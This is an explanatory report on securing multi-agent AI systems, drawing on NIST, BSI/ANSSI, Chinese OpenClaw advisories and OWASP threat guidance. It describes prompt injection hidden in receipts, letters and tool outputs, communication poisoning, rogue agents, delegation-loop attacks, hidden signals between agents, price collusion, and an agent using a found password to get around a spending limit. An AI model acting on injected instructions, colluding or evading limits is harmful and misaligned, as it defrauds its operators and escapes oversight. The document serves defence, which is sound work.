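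It is difficult to tell who is behind a crowd of agents. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million registered agents, but security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human owners. This gap does not prove fraud, since one person can run many agents for good reasons. But the number of agents recommending a seller is a poor measure of how many people trust it.

Public tools are another risk. The procurement agent might use a free price-comparison tool that thousands of other agents also use. If an attacker alters the tool, its results could carry hidden instructions to all of them within hours, even though their owners have no connection. Publishers can sign their tools so that agents can detect a forged version, and the registry that lists a tool can withdraw it. But no single operator can stop an infection that has spread to other registries.

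The company can still cap its own agent's spending and number of actions per hour, have it treat everything from outside as untrusted, and require a person to approve any purchase. The table compares the controls on the procurement agent in the three settings.

| Control | Inside the company | In the marketplace | On the open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit what the agent can access and spend | Company | Company | Company |
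| Set the format and meaning of messages | Company | Marketplace | Only by voluntary standard |
| Inspect the other agents | Company | Only if the terms require disclosure | Unavailable |
| Test all the agents together | Company | Participants jointly | Unavailable, except with imitation strangers |
| Trace a failure through every log | Company | Participants, with shared records | Only among voluntary participants |
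| Stop every agent involved | Company | Marketplace, on its own platform | Nobody |
| Reverse a purchase | Company | Cooling-off period or dispute process | Depends on the seller, payment provider and law |

A spending limit that is safe inside the company may therefore be too high outside it. A $10,000 limit might be reasonable while a manager can cancel any order, but before the agent deals with outsiders, the company should lower the limit or require advance approval of orders.

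The three settings are simpler than real life. Since January 2026, Mastercard's Agent Pay has let some Australian cardholders authorise agents to make purchases, and the merchant and the banks can recognise that an agent made the payment. A buyer and seller who are otherwise strangers can therefore share some rules about payment but none about negotiation or data. Reid and colleagues cautiously classify a system by the minimum governance its agents share, but a company should also check each control separately.

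### How well the evidence supports the framework

Experiments provide good evidence that many of these failures can happen. Reid and colleagues cite Cemri and colleagues, who found that about a third of the failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents. Barrak studied a system in which one agent planned, another carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that models leaked private information in about 40% of tests that involved summarising meetings, even when explicitly told to protect it.

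The evidence on conflicting goals comes largely from simulations. Piatti and colleagues had groups of agents share resources such as a fishery. In most rounds, the agents quickly used up the resource, although a sustainable strategy was available. This result supports the advice to enforce limits through the shared platform. But the agents had neutral instructions, and a company would presumably tell its agents not to exhaust a resource it depends on.

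Reid and colleagues cite evidence of price collusion from a real market, German petrol stations. After stations adopted pricing algorithms, profit margins rose by roughly 36% in areas with two or three competitors. The figure shows that software can keep prices high without communicating, but it does not measure how often today's agents do so, because those algorithms did not use language models.

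None of this shows how common the failures are in companies. Reid and colleagues write that data on real failures remains scarce, partly because organisations fear for their reputations, and that public databases miss smaller problems that companies find internally. They consulted ten people about industry practice, which is enough to identify some common patterns but not to estimate failure rates.

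Other parts of the framework rely on analogies. Reid and colleagues compare agents under shared rules to international flights, which are routine because countries follow the same rules. The comparison shows that organisations can cooperate safely without one of them controlling everything. But airlines are few and need licences, while almost anyone can deploy an agent. Similarly, a stock exchange can halt trading because it runs the market, but no one runs the open internet.

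Reid and colleagues used expert judgement to define the three settings and match controls to failures. This is reasonable, since who controls an agent clearly affects who can inspect or stop it. But they do not report that any organisation has used the framework, or compare its results with those of another method. In its summary of their work, the department calls the framework "world-first", which is a claim about novelty, not effectiveness.

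Some of the controls are used much more widely than others. Companies have long used access limits, expiring credentials and logs in ordinary computing, and AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires logging the full chain of an agent's actions. Barrak's study supports structured handoffs, as do GitHub's engineers, who blamed failures between agents more on missing structure than on weak models. Some evidence also supports having a separate program paraphrase messages between agents, which blocks many but not all hidden signals.

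Controls that need several organisations to cooperate are much less tested. In 2025, the payments network Swift ran a trial in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns but not customer data. The trial suggests that competitors will cooperate against a common threat, but it did not test how their agents would behave together. Researchers are still developing shared test environments for agents from different organisations.

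Several of the proposed controls do not yet exist on the open internet. Reid and colleagues write that no reputation system in use both resists Sybil attacks and encourages honest negative reports. The technical standards for agent identity are mature, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials. Reid and colleagues say the closest model is Let's Encrypt, which made secure websites nearly universal by issuing free certificates automatically. But its certificates show only that someone controls a web address. An agent's credential would also have to identify who is responsible for the agent, which is harder to automate.

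## NIST's planned controls for multi-agent systems

NIST plans numbered security requirements for multi-agent systems that an auditor can check one by one. These would be more exact than the range of controls that Reid and colleagues offer organisations to choose from. As of early December 2026, NIST has not published a draft.

The requirements would come from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, which US federal agencies must use. It has more than 1,000 controls and enhancements in 20 families, such as access control (AC) and configuration management (CM). Earlier NIST controls became de facto standards in finance, health care and defence contracting, according to Digital Health Insights' *NIST retrofits cybersecurity playbook for AI age* (2025).

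### From a catalogue to an overlay

An organisation starts with a baseline, which is a set of controls preselected according to whether a breach of the system would do low, moderate or high harm. It then adjusts that set to its own circumstances, so it does not need the whole catalogue.

An overlay is a ready-made adjustment to the control baseline for one kind of system. Its author can add, remove or modify controls, explain how to apply them, and fill in values that the catalogue leaves blank, such as how often to review permissions. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes the result as a "fully-specified" set of controls, enhancements and supplementary guidance.

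*Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025) sets out the method in four steps. An organisation identifies how it uses AI, assesses the risks, selects and tailors controls, and compares them with the controls it already has. The example is model poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model to make it misbehave. The paper lists 11 controls and enhancements that might help, including least privilege, system monitoring and input validation. Many organisations will already have most of these in place somewhere, so the last step is to check whether they also cover the model.

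The method assumes that an organisation already runs a security programme and has decided how much risk it will accept. A small company that has done neither would have to do both first.

### The expense-claim scenario

NIST (2025) released the concept paper for the overlays on 14 August 2025. It proposes five use cases: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and the work of AI developers.

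The multi-agent scenario is a system that reimburses employees' expenses. According to Abaya, of the technology company Pellera, some agents extract data from receipts and forms, others check claims against company policy, and others route approved claims for payment. The checking agents often use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant policy passages and gives them to the model along with the claim.

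This is a good test case because it begins with documents that the company did not write and ends in a payment. A hotel receipt could contain hidden instructions, like the supplier's invoice in the earlier example. An attacker could also alter the policy library, for example by raising the meal limit from $75 to $750. The checking agents would then approve inflated claims while working as designed.

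The scenario is also an easy one, because the work follows a fixed order and one company runs all the agents. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes multi-agent systems much as it describes single agents, adding that the agents coordinate and "operate cooperatively". That description leaves out the retailer's refund agents with conflicting goals and the procurement agent that negotiates with a supplier's agent. An overlay written only for the expense system would help little with either.

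Abaya, a company that sells security services, expects NIST's multi-agent overlay to include controls on communication between agents and monitoring of the whole system for unexpected behaviour. This forecast is reasonable, but NIST has not yet chosen the controls.

### What least privilege would need for several agents

An overlay would have to add a lot to controls such as AC-6, which requires an organisation to allow only the access that users, or processes acting for them, need for their assigned tasks. For an ordinary expense application, an administrator can meet this requirement by giving the program one account with a short list of permissions.

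The phrase "processes acting for them" becomes ambiguous when a system has several agents. A payment agent, for example, could be acting for the employee who made a claim, the manager who approved it or the finance department. An overlay would have to require a separate account for each agent and a record of whose authority it is using.

Temporary agents are harder to cover. Suppose the checking agent creates four helpers for each claim, including one that looks up normal hotel prices in Chicago. At 200 claims a day, the system creates 72,000 helpers in a 90-day quarter. An enhancement to AC-6 requires periodic reviews of privileges but leaves the frequency blank. A quarterly review works for employees but would miss nearly every helper. The overlay could instead require a check whenever an agent creates another. The new agent would receive only permissions listed for its subtask and held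 by its parent, and would lose them when the claim closed.

An auditor could test that rule using NIST's companion volume, SP 800-53A, which contains procedures for assessing each control by examining records, interviewing staff and testing the system. The auditor could pick a helper from the log, compare its permissions with the list, and then check that a similar helper is blocked when it tries to open the payroll database.

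Even a strict version of AC-6, the least-privilege control, would not stop the forged receipt or the false invoice. The overlay would have to combine AC-6 with another control, such as SI-10 on input validation, and state that the second control applies to messages from other agents as well as to uploaded files. The payment service could then refuse any claim that lacked a valid record of the policy check, but it would still pay if the receipt had fooled the checking agent.

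### What NIST has drafted since 2025

NIST planned to publish its first draft overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. On 8 January 2026, it instead published an annotated outline for predictive AI, such as systems that score loan applications or screen résumés. NIST (2026) asked readers whether the outline's structure and level of detail were right, and said the content would go into two reports, NISTIR 8605 and 8605A. Comments were due by 13 February.

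That outline is still the newest overlay text on NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, last updated on 20 October 2026. The page still lists multi-agent systems among the "proposed" use cases and gives no date for a draft. Fiscal year 2026 ended on 30 September without a complete draft of any of the five overlays on the page.

The October update renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). NIST attributes the change to an executive order of 29 September 2026, which requires federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". Documents from before the order keep their old wording.

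The new term, "super intelligence" (SI), also covers systems that are no more capable than people. For example, an agent that reads taxi receipts is now an "SI agent". The abbreviation can be confusing because the SP 800-53 catalogue already uses SI for its System and Information Integrity family, which includes SI-10, the input validation control. Anyone looking for NIST's work on agents now has to search for both the old and new terms.

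### Agents that share an account

A separate project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence deals with how agents prove who they are and what they may do. The center builds example systems from commercial products. The project began in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026).

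Many companies have long given programs a generic service account, a login that belongs to no particular person. If all the expense agents log in as "finance-bot", the payment system's records show only that finance-bot checked a claim and paid it. Nobody can tell from those records whether one agent did both jobs, so the company loses the separation of duties that was a reason for having several agents.

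Agents that use a person's login cause similar problems. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* calls this practice common and warns that it lets the agent impersonate the user. The post also criticises long-lived API keys (secret strings that a program presents to a service), which companies often leave unprotected in configuration files and logs. Like IMDA and the Five Eyes agencies, NIST wants each agent to have its own identity.

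Booth and colleagues list six standards that the project might use.

| Standard | What it does | How the expense system might use it |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Connects agents to tools and data | The checking agent searches the policy library |
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | Issues tokens that grant limited access | The payment agent gets a token for one payment service |
| OpenID Connect | Conveys who has logged in | The system knows which employee made the claim |
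| SPIFFE and its implementation SPIRE | Issue cryptographic identities to running software | Each agent proves which agent it is |
| SCIM | Creates, updates and removes identities across systems | A retired agent loses all its accounts at once |
| NGAC | Grants access according to attributes and relationships | A checking agent opens claims from its own division only |

Most of these standards predate AI agents, which is an advantage because many companies already use OAuth and OpenID Connect for their employees and can extend them to agents. The list does not include A2A, but Booth and colleagues invite suggestions for other standards.

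### Delegation from one agent to another

Booth and colleagues treat delegation mainly as passing from a person to an agent. They describe "access delegation" in terms of linking users' identities to agents, and they ask how to handle an agent acting "on behalf of" someone, but not what should happen when that agent passes the work to a second one. In the expense system, their approach would cover the employee who submits a receipt but not the handoff from the checking agent to the payment agent.

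The August post also points to Transaction Tokens, an emerging specification that carries information about authority along a chain of people and agents, with the authority narrowing at each delegation. Suppose an employee claims $180 for a hotel. The system could issue a signed token containing her identity, the claim number and the amount. Each agent would pass the token on with its request, and the payment service would refuse to pay $1,800 on a token for $180. The token would not help if the original claim relied on a forged receipt for $1,800.

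NIST also mentions Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension. A rich request can specify a single payment, its payee and the maximum amount, whereas an ordinary token might permit payments in general. Together, the two specifications would give engineers a way to implement the Five Eyes agencies' grant chains.

A reader who commented on the post pointed out that the work can drift from what the person originally asked for even when every identity in the chain is known and every authorisation is valid. Tokens limit what each agent may do, but they do not establish that an action still serves the original request.

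NIST warns against relying on a person to confirm each step. People who see too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading, and attackers already exploit this by flooding users with login prompts. If three expense agents each ask for approval twice per claim, 50 claims produce 300 prompts. NIST suggests looking at approved "flight plans", in which a person agrees to a set of actions in advance. This suits expense claims, where the steps are known, better than a swarm that decides on its steps as it goes.

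The first phase of the identity project covers only agents inside an enterprise. Booth and colleagues exclude external agents that come from untrusted sources, which is the hardest of the three settings in the Australian report. Later phases may include public-facing agents.

The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST followed the August post with a second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), on 27 October. NIST plans to end the project with a practice guide that includes working examples from its laboratory, which would give engineers far more detail than a blog post can.

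### The AI Agent Standards Initiative and related work

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026 to support secure agents that can work with each other's systems. According to the law firm Pillsbury, two consultations accompanied the initiative. One asked for information on securing agents, with comments due on 9 March, and the other was a series of listening sessions on barriers to AI adoption, including in finance.

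*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reports that the request for information drew over 80 substantive comments. The initiative appears to have produced consultations rather than standards so far.

The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Under that name, it helped write NIST, NSA and CISA's October guidance on agent incidents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The guidance's definition of an agent system includes several sub-agents with software that orchestrates them, so the practices apply to multi-agent systems. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks, but companies that deploy such agents may also use them.

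The definition of a "control incident" covers only agent actions that neither the operator nor an adversary directed, so it leaves out the attacks that most of the other guidance addresses. For example, an expense agent that found a forgotten password and used it to get around a spending limit could qualify, but not if it was following instructions in a forged receipt. A company would want to preserve evidence and shut the agents down in either case.

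NIST is also writing a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) released a preliminary draft for comment on 16 December 2025. In May 2026, NIST's roadmap still included an initial public draft, possibly a second public draft, and a final version (NIST, 2026). The profile is more strategic than the overlays. A security manager could use it to decide how much attention agents deserve, but the engineers building the expense system will need the overlay to know what to configure.

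### Precise controls and slow delivery

NIST started the overlays partly because existing guidelines are often too general to assess consistently. The documents from Singapore and the Five Eyes countries have this problem. An auditor cannot easily decide whether a company has set "strict boundaries" on handoffs, or whether it should have added message authentication that was advised only "if needed". A control with a number, a fixed value and a test procedure leaves much less room for disagreement. It can also go straight into a contract, and Digital Health Insights expects that the overlays could eventually shape federal procurement.

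Even with precise controls, a company could pass every item and still pay forged claims, because auditors will check what they can verify. They can confirm that every agent has a separate account, but they will find it much harder to confirm that the checking agent assesses receipts sensibly, or that the agents together won't do something none of them did in testing.

The delay is harder to defend. Nearly 16 months after the concept paper, NIST has published no text for the multi-agent overlay. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore published version 1.0 of its addendum eight months after the public draft, and IMDA revised its framework after four months. Meanwhile, companies building multi-agent systems are settling on designs that will be expensive to change later.

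NIST has reasons to go slowly. If it had published an overlay in the spring with detailed rules on MCP sessions, the overlay would already need revision to fit the protocol's July 2026 version. The attack taxonomy that the overlays draw on is also changing, and a new draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), came out on 9 November. But NIST could allow for these changes by labelling an early version as a draft, as it did with predictive AI. Even a rough outline for the expense system would let companies find out which controls are impractical.

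Organizations do not have to wait for NIST's multi-agent overlay because, as Pillitteri and Vassilev point out, anyone can write one. A company with a multi-agent expense system could begin with three existing controls. It could extend least privilege (AC-6) to temporary agents, apply input validation (SI-10) to every message between agents, and bring prompts and the policy library under configuration change control (CM-3), so that nobody could raise the meal limit without a review. Its auditors would recognise the control numbers and already have procedures for them. The overlay would be less useful to a business partner, whose own overlay might set different rules for the same handoff between the two companies' systems. Only a shared document from NIST or an industry group would settle which rules apply.

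## Guidance from security agencies in Germany, France, China and elsewhere

Engineers have had European design principles for systems built on large language models since 2025, while NIST has yet to write its multi-agent controls. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and its French counterpart, ANSSI, set out the principles in a joint paper, which ANSSI's *Jointly led international publications* dates to 11 August 2025. The paper came out more than two months before Singapore's draft addendum and almost nine months before what Mayer Brown calls the Five Eyes nations' first cybersecurity guidance on agentic AI. Its subtitle, "Foundation for Secure Agentic Systems", shows that BSI and ANSSI had agents in mind. They wrote it for system architects, operators and public authorities, according to a BSI official's presentation, *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung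 gemeinsamer Aufgaben* (Kühn, 2025).

### How zero trust works

Many organisations used to protect their networks mainly at the edge, with a firewall, while machines inside largely trusted each other. An attacker who stole one employee's password could often move from machine to machine. Under zero trust, a system does not trust any person, device or program just because it is inside the network. According to NKCS's *BSI Zero Trust position paper published*, BSI's version starts from "assume breach", which means that designers act as if an attacker is already inside, and gives every entity in the infrastructure minimal rights.

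NIST described the usual mechanism in 2020. An enforcement point controls access to each resource, such as a database. It sends each request to a separate decision point, which checks who made the request, what it is for and whether the circumstances justify it. If the decision point approves the request, the enforcement point allows access for that session only.

Suppose a hospital has three agents. One reads referral letters from outside doctors, another retrieves patient records, and a third books appointments and writes to patients. If the agents trust each other because they all belong to the hospital, the records agent will fetch whatever the letter reader requests. An attacker could then obtain someone else's medical history by hiding a request for it in a letter. With zero trust, an access control on the records would check that each request concerns the patient in the referral, and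 would refuse the attacker's request.

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's permission check on every request applies zero trust to agents. Zero trust also covers the people, computers and databases around the agents, so the hospital would check a doctor's laptop as well as the booking agent.

### The six principles

A catalogue entry from Universidad de los Andes in Colombia lists six principles from the BSI and ANSSI paper, *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*. The principles are meant to reduce three kinds of attack. Evasion attacks use input, such as a prompt injection, to make a working model misbehave. Poisoning attacks corrupt the data that a model learns from or relies on. Privacy attacks extract confidential information.

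The hospital could apply the principles like this:

| Principle | A possible use in the hospital |
|---|---|
| Authentication and authorisation | The records database checks which agent is asking and which patient the request concerns |
| Input and output restrictions | The letter reader returns only a name, a date of birth, an address and a department code |
| Sandboxing | The letter reader runs in a contained environment without internet access |
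| Monitoring, reporting and controlling | Staff get an alert, and can stop the agents, if one letter leads to requests for several patients' records |
| Threat intelligence | The security team hears of a new way to hide text in PDF files and tests the letter reader against it |
| Awareness | Receptionists learn that a tidy summary may come from a forged letter |

All six would also help with a single agent. In a multi-agent system, the designer has to apply them at every connection, because the booking agent needs protection from the letter reader as well as from the outside world.

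BSI and ANSSI do not prescribe specific technologies, whereas the Five Eyes agencies name mutual TLS for communication between agents. Because BSI and ANSSI's principles are not tied to a technology, they did not become outdated when the Model Context Protocol changed in July 2026. However, two hospitals could both follow these principles and still build agents that cannot verify each other's identity.

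The checks don't have to slow the system much. If each takes 50 milliseconds and a referral needs 20 of them, they add one second. Writing the rules takes more effort, because someone has to decide which records each agent needs for each kind of appointment and update the rules when a department changes how it works.

### Trusting what an agent writes

Permission checks do not help when an authorised agent passes on a false claim, as in the earlier invoice fraud. For example, a forged referral letter might say that the patient has moved and give the attacker's address. The agent that reads the letter would pass the address on in the correct field. The booking agent has permission to write to patients, so it would send the appointment details to the attacker.

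Kühn warns in a summary of the paper that blindly trusting a language model's outputs is dangerous and that running a system fully autonomously, without human oversight, is not advisable. A message from another agent is also a model's output, so the booking agent should not trust it blindly either. It could compare the address with the hospital's patient register and hold the letter if they differ. The NSA later gave similar advice for systems that use MCP.

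ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), a short notice about the paper, also mentions making the system's decisions transparent and having people supervise critical ones. An agent's own account of its decision is weak evidence, because a model can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. The hospital would learn more by keeping the original letter, the messages between the agents and every database request.

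Critical decisions are also easy to miss. Booking an appointment looks routine, but sending medical details to a new address can do serious harm. If the hospital receives 300 referrals a day and 2% contain a new address, staff would need to check only six, which they could do properly. They could not be expected to check all 300 with the same care.

Zero trust is harder to extend to agents that another organisation runs. If the outside doctor's practice has its own agent, the hospital cannot put a gate inside the practice's system, but it can put one where the practice's messages arrive and limit what those messages can trigger. BSI's position paper on zero trust considers initial approaches that span several organisations, but it concerns IT infrastructure in general.

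### Other work from BSI, ANSSI and their partners

BSI has since published a guide to countermeasures against evasion attacks, including technical filters, careful prompt design and organisational protections. According to The Decoder, BSI warns in the guide that "currently there is no single bullet proof solution". Agentic systems are especially at risk. This supports limiting what a manipulated agent can do.

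When OpenClaw was new, BSI urged that only IT experts use it. A spokesperson said the agency was working on clear security criteria and best practices for AI agents, according to osna.fm's *BSI Issues AI‑Agent Security Guidelines, Urges IT Experts Only to Use OpenClaw*. ANSSI's April 2024 recommendations for generative AI do not cover agents, as the French cybersecurity hub Campus Cyber points out.

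A wider group of countries has worked on AI security in general. BSI and India's CERT-In signed ANSSI's *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), which also links to South Korea's National Intelligence Service. Kühn describes it as a high-level analysis of cyber risks, including those in the supply chain, with checklists in an annex. An organisation could use it to decide whether an AI system is worth the risk before considering how agents should exchange messages.

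The G7 countries, which include Japan, have a more specific project, a software bill of materials for AI, which lists the components in a system. In the hospital, this list could show that all three agents depend on the same model and so may share its weaknesses. It could also help the security team find every agent that uses a compromised tool. The hospital would still need a map of which agents send messages to each other, because the list does not show this.

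### China's response to OpenClaw

Chinese authorities published several pieces of security advice on OpenClaw in early 2026, as people across the country rushed to install it. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, warned that the default settings left many systems open to connections from any internet address. Remote users did not have to authenticate, and the software might store API keys and chat records in plain text, China Daily (2026) reported. CNCERT also warned that OpenClaw agents might exceed their permissions or ignore their users' instructions.

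These basic weaknesses do particular damage when agents communicate. If an assistant accepts commands from anyone who can reach it, an attacker can pose as another agent without stealing anything. If the keys are stored in plain text, an attacker who gets into one machine can use them to impersonate its agent elsewhere, even after the owner closes the original connection. Mutual authentication adds little protection until the owner fixes both problems.

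On 11 March, a vulnerability database under China's industry ministry issued "six dos and six don'ts" for using OpenClaw in offices, IT operations, personal assistance and financial trading. The advice included installing official updates, strictly limiting internet exposure and following the principle of least privilege, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12): MIIT Warns of Security Risks in OpenClaw* (2026). ThaiCERT, Thailand's national response team, relayed CNCERT's warning days later in *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026).

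CNCERT and the Cyber Security Association of China followed with longer guidance on 22 March. According to CGTN (2026), they recommended that ordinary users install OpenClaw on a dedicated device, in a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) or in a container (a lighter form of isolation). The UK's NCSC later recommended sandboxes for agents too.

Isolation protects the computer and its files but, like segmentation, leaves the permitted channels open. Suppose a shop runs one OpenClaw assistant to answer customers and another to manage its stock. Each runs in its own virtual machine, but they share a group chat. A customer writes that the manager has approved a free replacement for a damaged television. The first assistant repeats this in the chat, and the second sends out a new television.

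The shop could restrict the chat to order numbers and set the stock assistant to release goods only when the shop's own database shows an approval. IMDA's OpenClaw case study, which recommends several assistants with narrow roles, is more relevant to this problem than the Chinese advice on dedicated machines.

CNCERT set separate expectations for users, companies, cloud providers and developers, according to MLex's *China issues detailed AI agent OpenClaw guidance as regulators deepen intervention* (2026). Including cloud providers is useful because they can correct a dangerous default for many people at once. If 10,000 customers rent a ready-made OpenClaw server, the provider can close an open connection in its template so that each customer doesn't have to find the right setting. A provider could also notice if hundreds of its customers' agents began sending similar messages to each other,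 which no single customer could see.

Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team issued advisory on secure deployment* (2026) records a further CNCERT advisory issued on 17 April. Another Chinese database listed 111 OpenClaw vulnerabilities between 14 and 28 April, or about seven a day, according to the People's Government of Hunan Province. China's computer virus response centre found many fake skill packages containing Trojans, programs that look useful but hide malicious code. A company that installs one such skill on several agents gives the attacker control of all of them, even if each machine is well isolated.

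China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has drafted a practice guide with security requirements for deploying and using OpenClaw-type agents, according to MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent*. Requirements for a whole class of software should stay useful longer than warnings about one product, since users can easily switch to a similar assistant with the same weaknesses.

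### China's policy on agents in general

On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued a broader document, the *Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development of AI Agents* (Xinhua, *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents*, 2026). It is partly meant to spread the use of agents. The University of Hong Kong's summary, *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026), counts 19 priority scenarios in areas such as energy, health care, the courts and banking, and contrasts China's top-down approach with IMDA's bottom-up one.

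The *Opinions* define agents as intelligent systems that can autonomously perceive, remember, decide, interact and execute, as translated by the newsletter Sinocism. This definition is broader than the Australian one because it does not require a language model. A Chinese company mapping its system might therefore have to count a warehouse robot that uses a different kind of AI as an agent. The definition also makes interaction a basic ability of every agent but does not specify whether agents interact with people, tools or other agents, so an engineer cannot derive a rule for handoffs from it.

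The 19 scenarios would bring agents into areas, such as energy supply, where the Five Eyes agencies advise against using them for now. Organisations that use agents in these areas, as the Chinese government encourages, will need stronger controls on how agents affect each other.

### Advice, standards and orders

The BSI and ANSSI paper is not mandatory, so neither agency can use it to make a hospital change its agents. In October 2026, BSI president Claudia Plattner called the AI industry's voluntary commitments insufficient, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz*. She was criticising companies that provide AI, but a hospital depends on those companies because it cannot correct a weakness inside a supplier's model.

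The European standards organisation ETSI has a formal standard, EN 304 223, which sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems in general. A hospital could write it into a supplier's contract, which would be difficult with a principle such as "awareness".

China has come closest to making its guidance compulsory, though only for part of the economy. In March, the central government warned state enterprises and agencies not to install OpenClaw on office computers. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* calls this a ban in its headline and a warning in its text. The difference may not matter much to employees of state-owned companies. The People's Bank of China separately warned about AI in finance.

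More binding rules may follow. The State Council's 2026 work plan called for faster progress on AI legislation, alongside laws on cybersecurity and supply chains, according to PolicyCN's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. For now, a state-owned bank that obeys the warning has no OpenClaw assistants on its office computers, so it needs no rules for how they interact there. It would still need such rules for any agents it builds and for customers' assistants that deal with the bank.

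## What industry consortia and vendors recommend

Some government advice on agents began as industry advice. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, for example, drew on threat lists from two industry bodies, OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance. OWASP published its first list of threats to AI agents in February 2025, six months before the German and French design principles and more than a year before the Five Eyes guidance.

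The current version of OWASP's *Agentic AI* (December 2025) lists 17 threats, two more than the original. It takes developers and security staff through six questions about their system, such as whether the agent relies on stored memory. The sixth is whether several agents interact. If they do, the guide advises readers to also consider three threats: communication poisoning, rogue agents and human attacks on multi-agent systems.

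### Three threats between agents

In communication poisoning, an attacker manipulates the messages between agents to spread false information or influence decisions. Suppose a retailer has a support agent that takes complaints, a fraud agent that checks them and a refund agent that pays. An attacker could change the fraud agent's "reject" to "approve" before it reaches the refund agent. OWASP also describes slower attacks, in which someone feeds the agents slightly misleading information over time or provokes so many disagreements that they cannot reach a decision.

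Its main controls are message authentication, rules for valid messages, monitoring, and agreement among several agents before critical decisions. These would stop the altered "reject", but they are weaker against the slow attacks, because each misleading message may come from a genuine agent. Attackers can also fake agreement, as in one of OWASP's scenarios, where an attacker forges messages to make it look as if the agents have agreed.

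A rogue agent is a malicious or compromised agent that works inside the system and escapes normal monitoring. In one scenario, it sends a fraudulent transaction through several agents with low privileges. At the retailer, one agent might confirm that the customer exists, another that the order exists, and a third that the amount is under the limit. Each answer is correct, but no agent or person checks whether the customer returned the goods.

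A compromised agent may also put malicious logic in its reasoning, which other agents read and pass on. OWASP notes that cryptographic attestation for language models does not exist yet, and instead recommends controlled hosting, regular attack tests and monitoring of inputs and outputs. The Five Eyes agencies recommend attestation, which is compatible with OWASP's position if they mean attestation of the program around the model.

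The third threat, human attacks on multi-agent systems, covers people who exploit delegation and trust between agents. In one scenario, a delegation loop, an attacker asks the support agent for access to other customers' orders, and the support agent forwards the request to an access agent. The access agent sends it back for confirmation. The support agent treats the returned request as already checked and confirms it, and the access agent treats that confirmation as the check. The access agent could prevent this by requiring a signed approval from a named person or service, regardless of how many agents have handled the request.

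OWASP collects its controls in "playbooks" that separate prevention, response and detection. Its multi-agent playbook has some useful measures that the government documents largely lack. OWASP recommends that operators who isolate a rogue agent also isolate its messages and memory, then watch for the agent trying to rejoin under another identity. It also recommends flagging any action that one agent refused and another later approved, which could expose someone who keeps resubmitting a rejected refund request until an agent accepts it.

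Like the Five Eyes guidance, the playbook recommends trust scores without giving a formula. It also sets no score at which an agent should lose access. An engineer who reads only this playbook will miss two important controls: mutual authentication between agents, which is in the identity playbook, and protection against abuse of MCP and A2A, which is mainly in the tools playbook.

### MAESTRO and the expense agent

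OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (April 2025) applies the threat list to example systems using a method called MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome). Huang introduced the method in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published on the Cloud Security Alliance's website in February 2025.

Engineers who model threats usually divide a system into components, mark the boundaries where trust changes, and work through a checklist at each one. The best-known checklist is STRIDE, which stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. MAESTRO adds seven layers, so the analyst also considers parts that ordinary software does not have.

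One of the guide's examples is an agent that handles expense claims. According to Elevate Consult's *Multi Agentic System Threat Modeling*, the agent's model extracts information from the claims and makes decisions using company policy and retrieved data. The table applies the seven layers to such a system and gives an example threat for each.

| Layer | What it contains | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
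| 1. Foundation models | The language model | Hidden text on a receipt changes how the model reads the claim |
| 2. Data operations | Stored and retrieved data | The agent retrieves last year's more generous travel policy |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Software that manages steps and tools | The agent calls the payment tool before the policy check |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers, containers and networks | An intruder copies the agent's credentials from a server |
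| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and alerts | The log omits the policy passage that the agent relied on |
| 6. Security and compliance | Access rules and legal duties, across all the layers | An old rule lets the agent approve its own exceptions |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Other agents, people and outside systems | A false travel agent confirms a trip that never happened |

The analyst then has to look for attacks that cross layers. The false trip enters at layer 7, is stored at layer 2, leads the model at layer 1 to treat it as real and triggers a payment at layer 3. A team that gave each layer to a different specialist could miss this path, because the stored record would look valid to the database specialist and the payment would look properly approved to the tools specialist.

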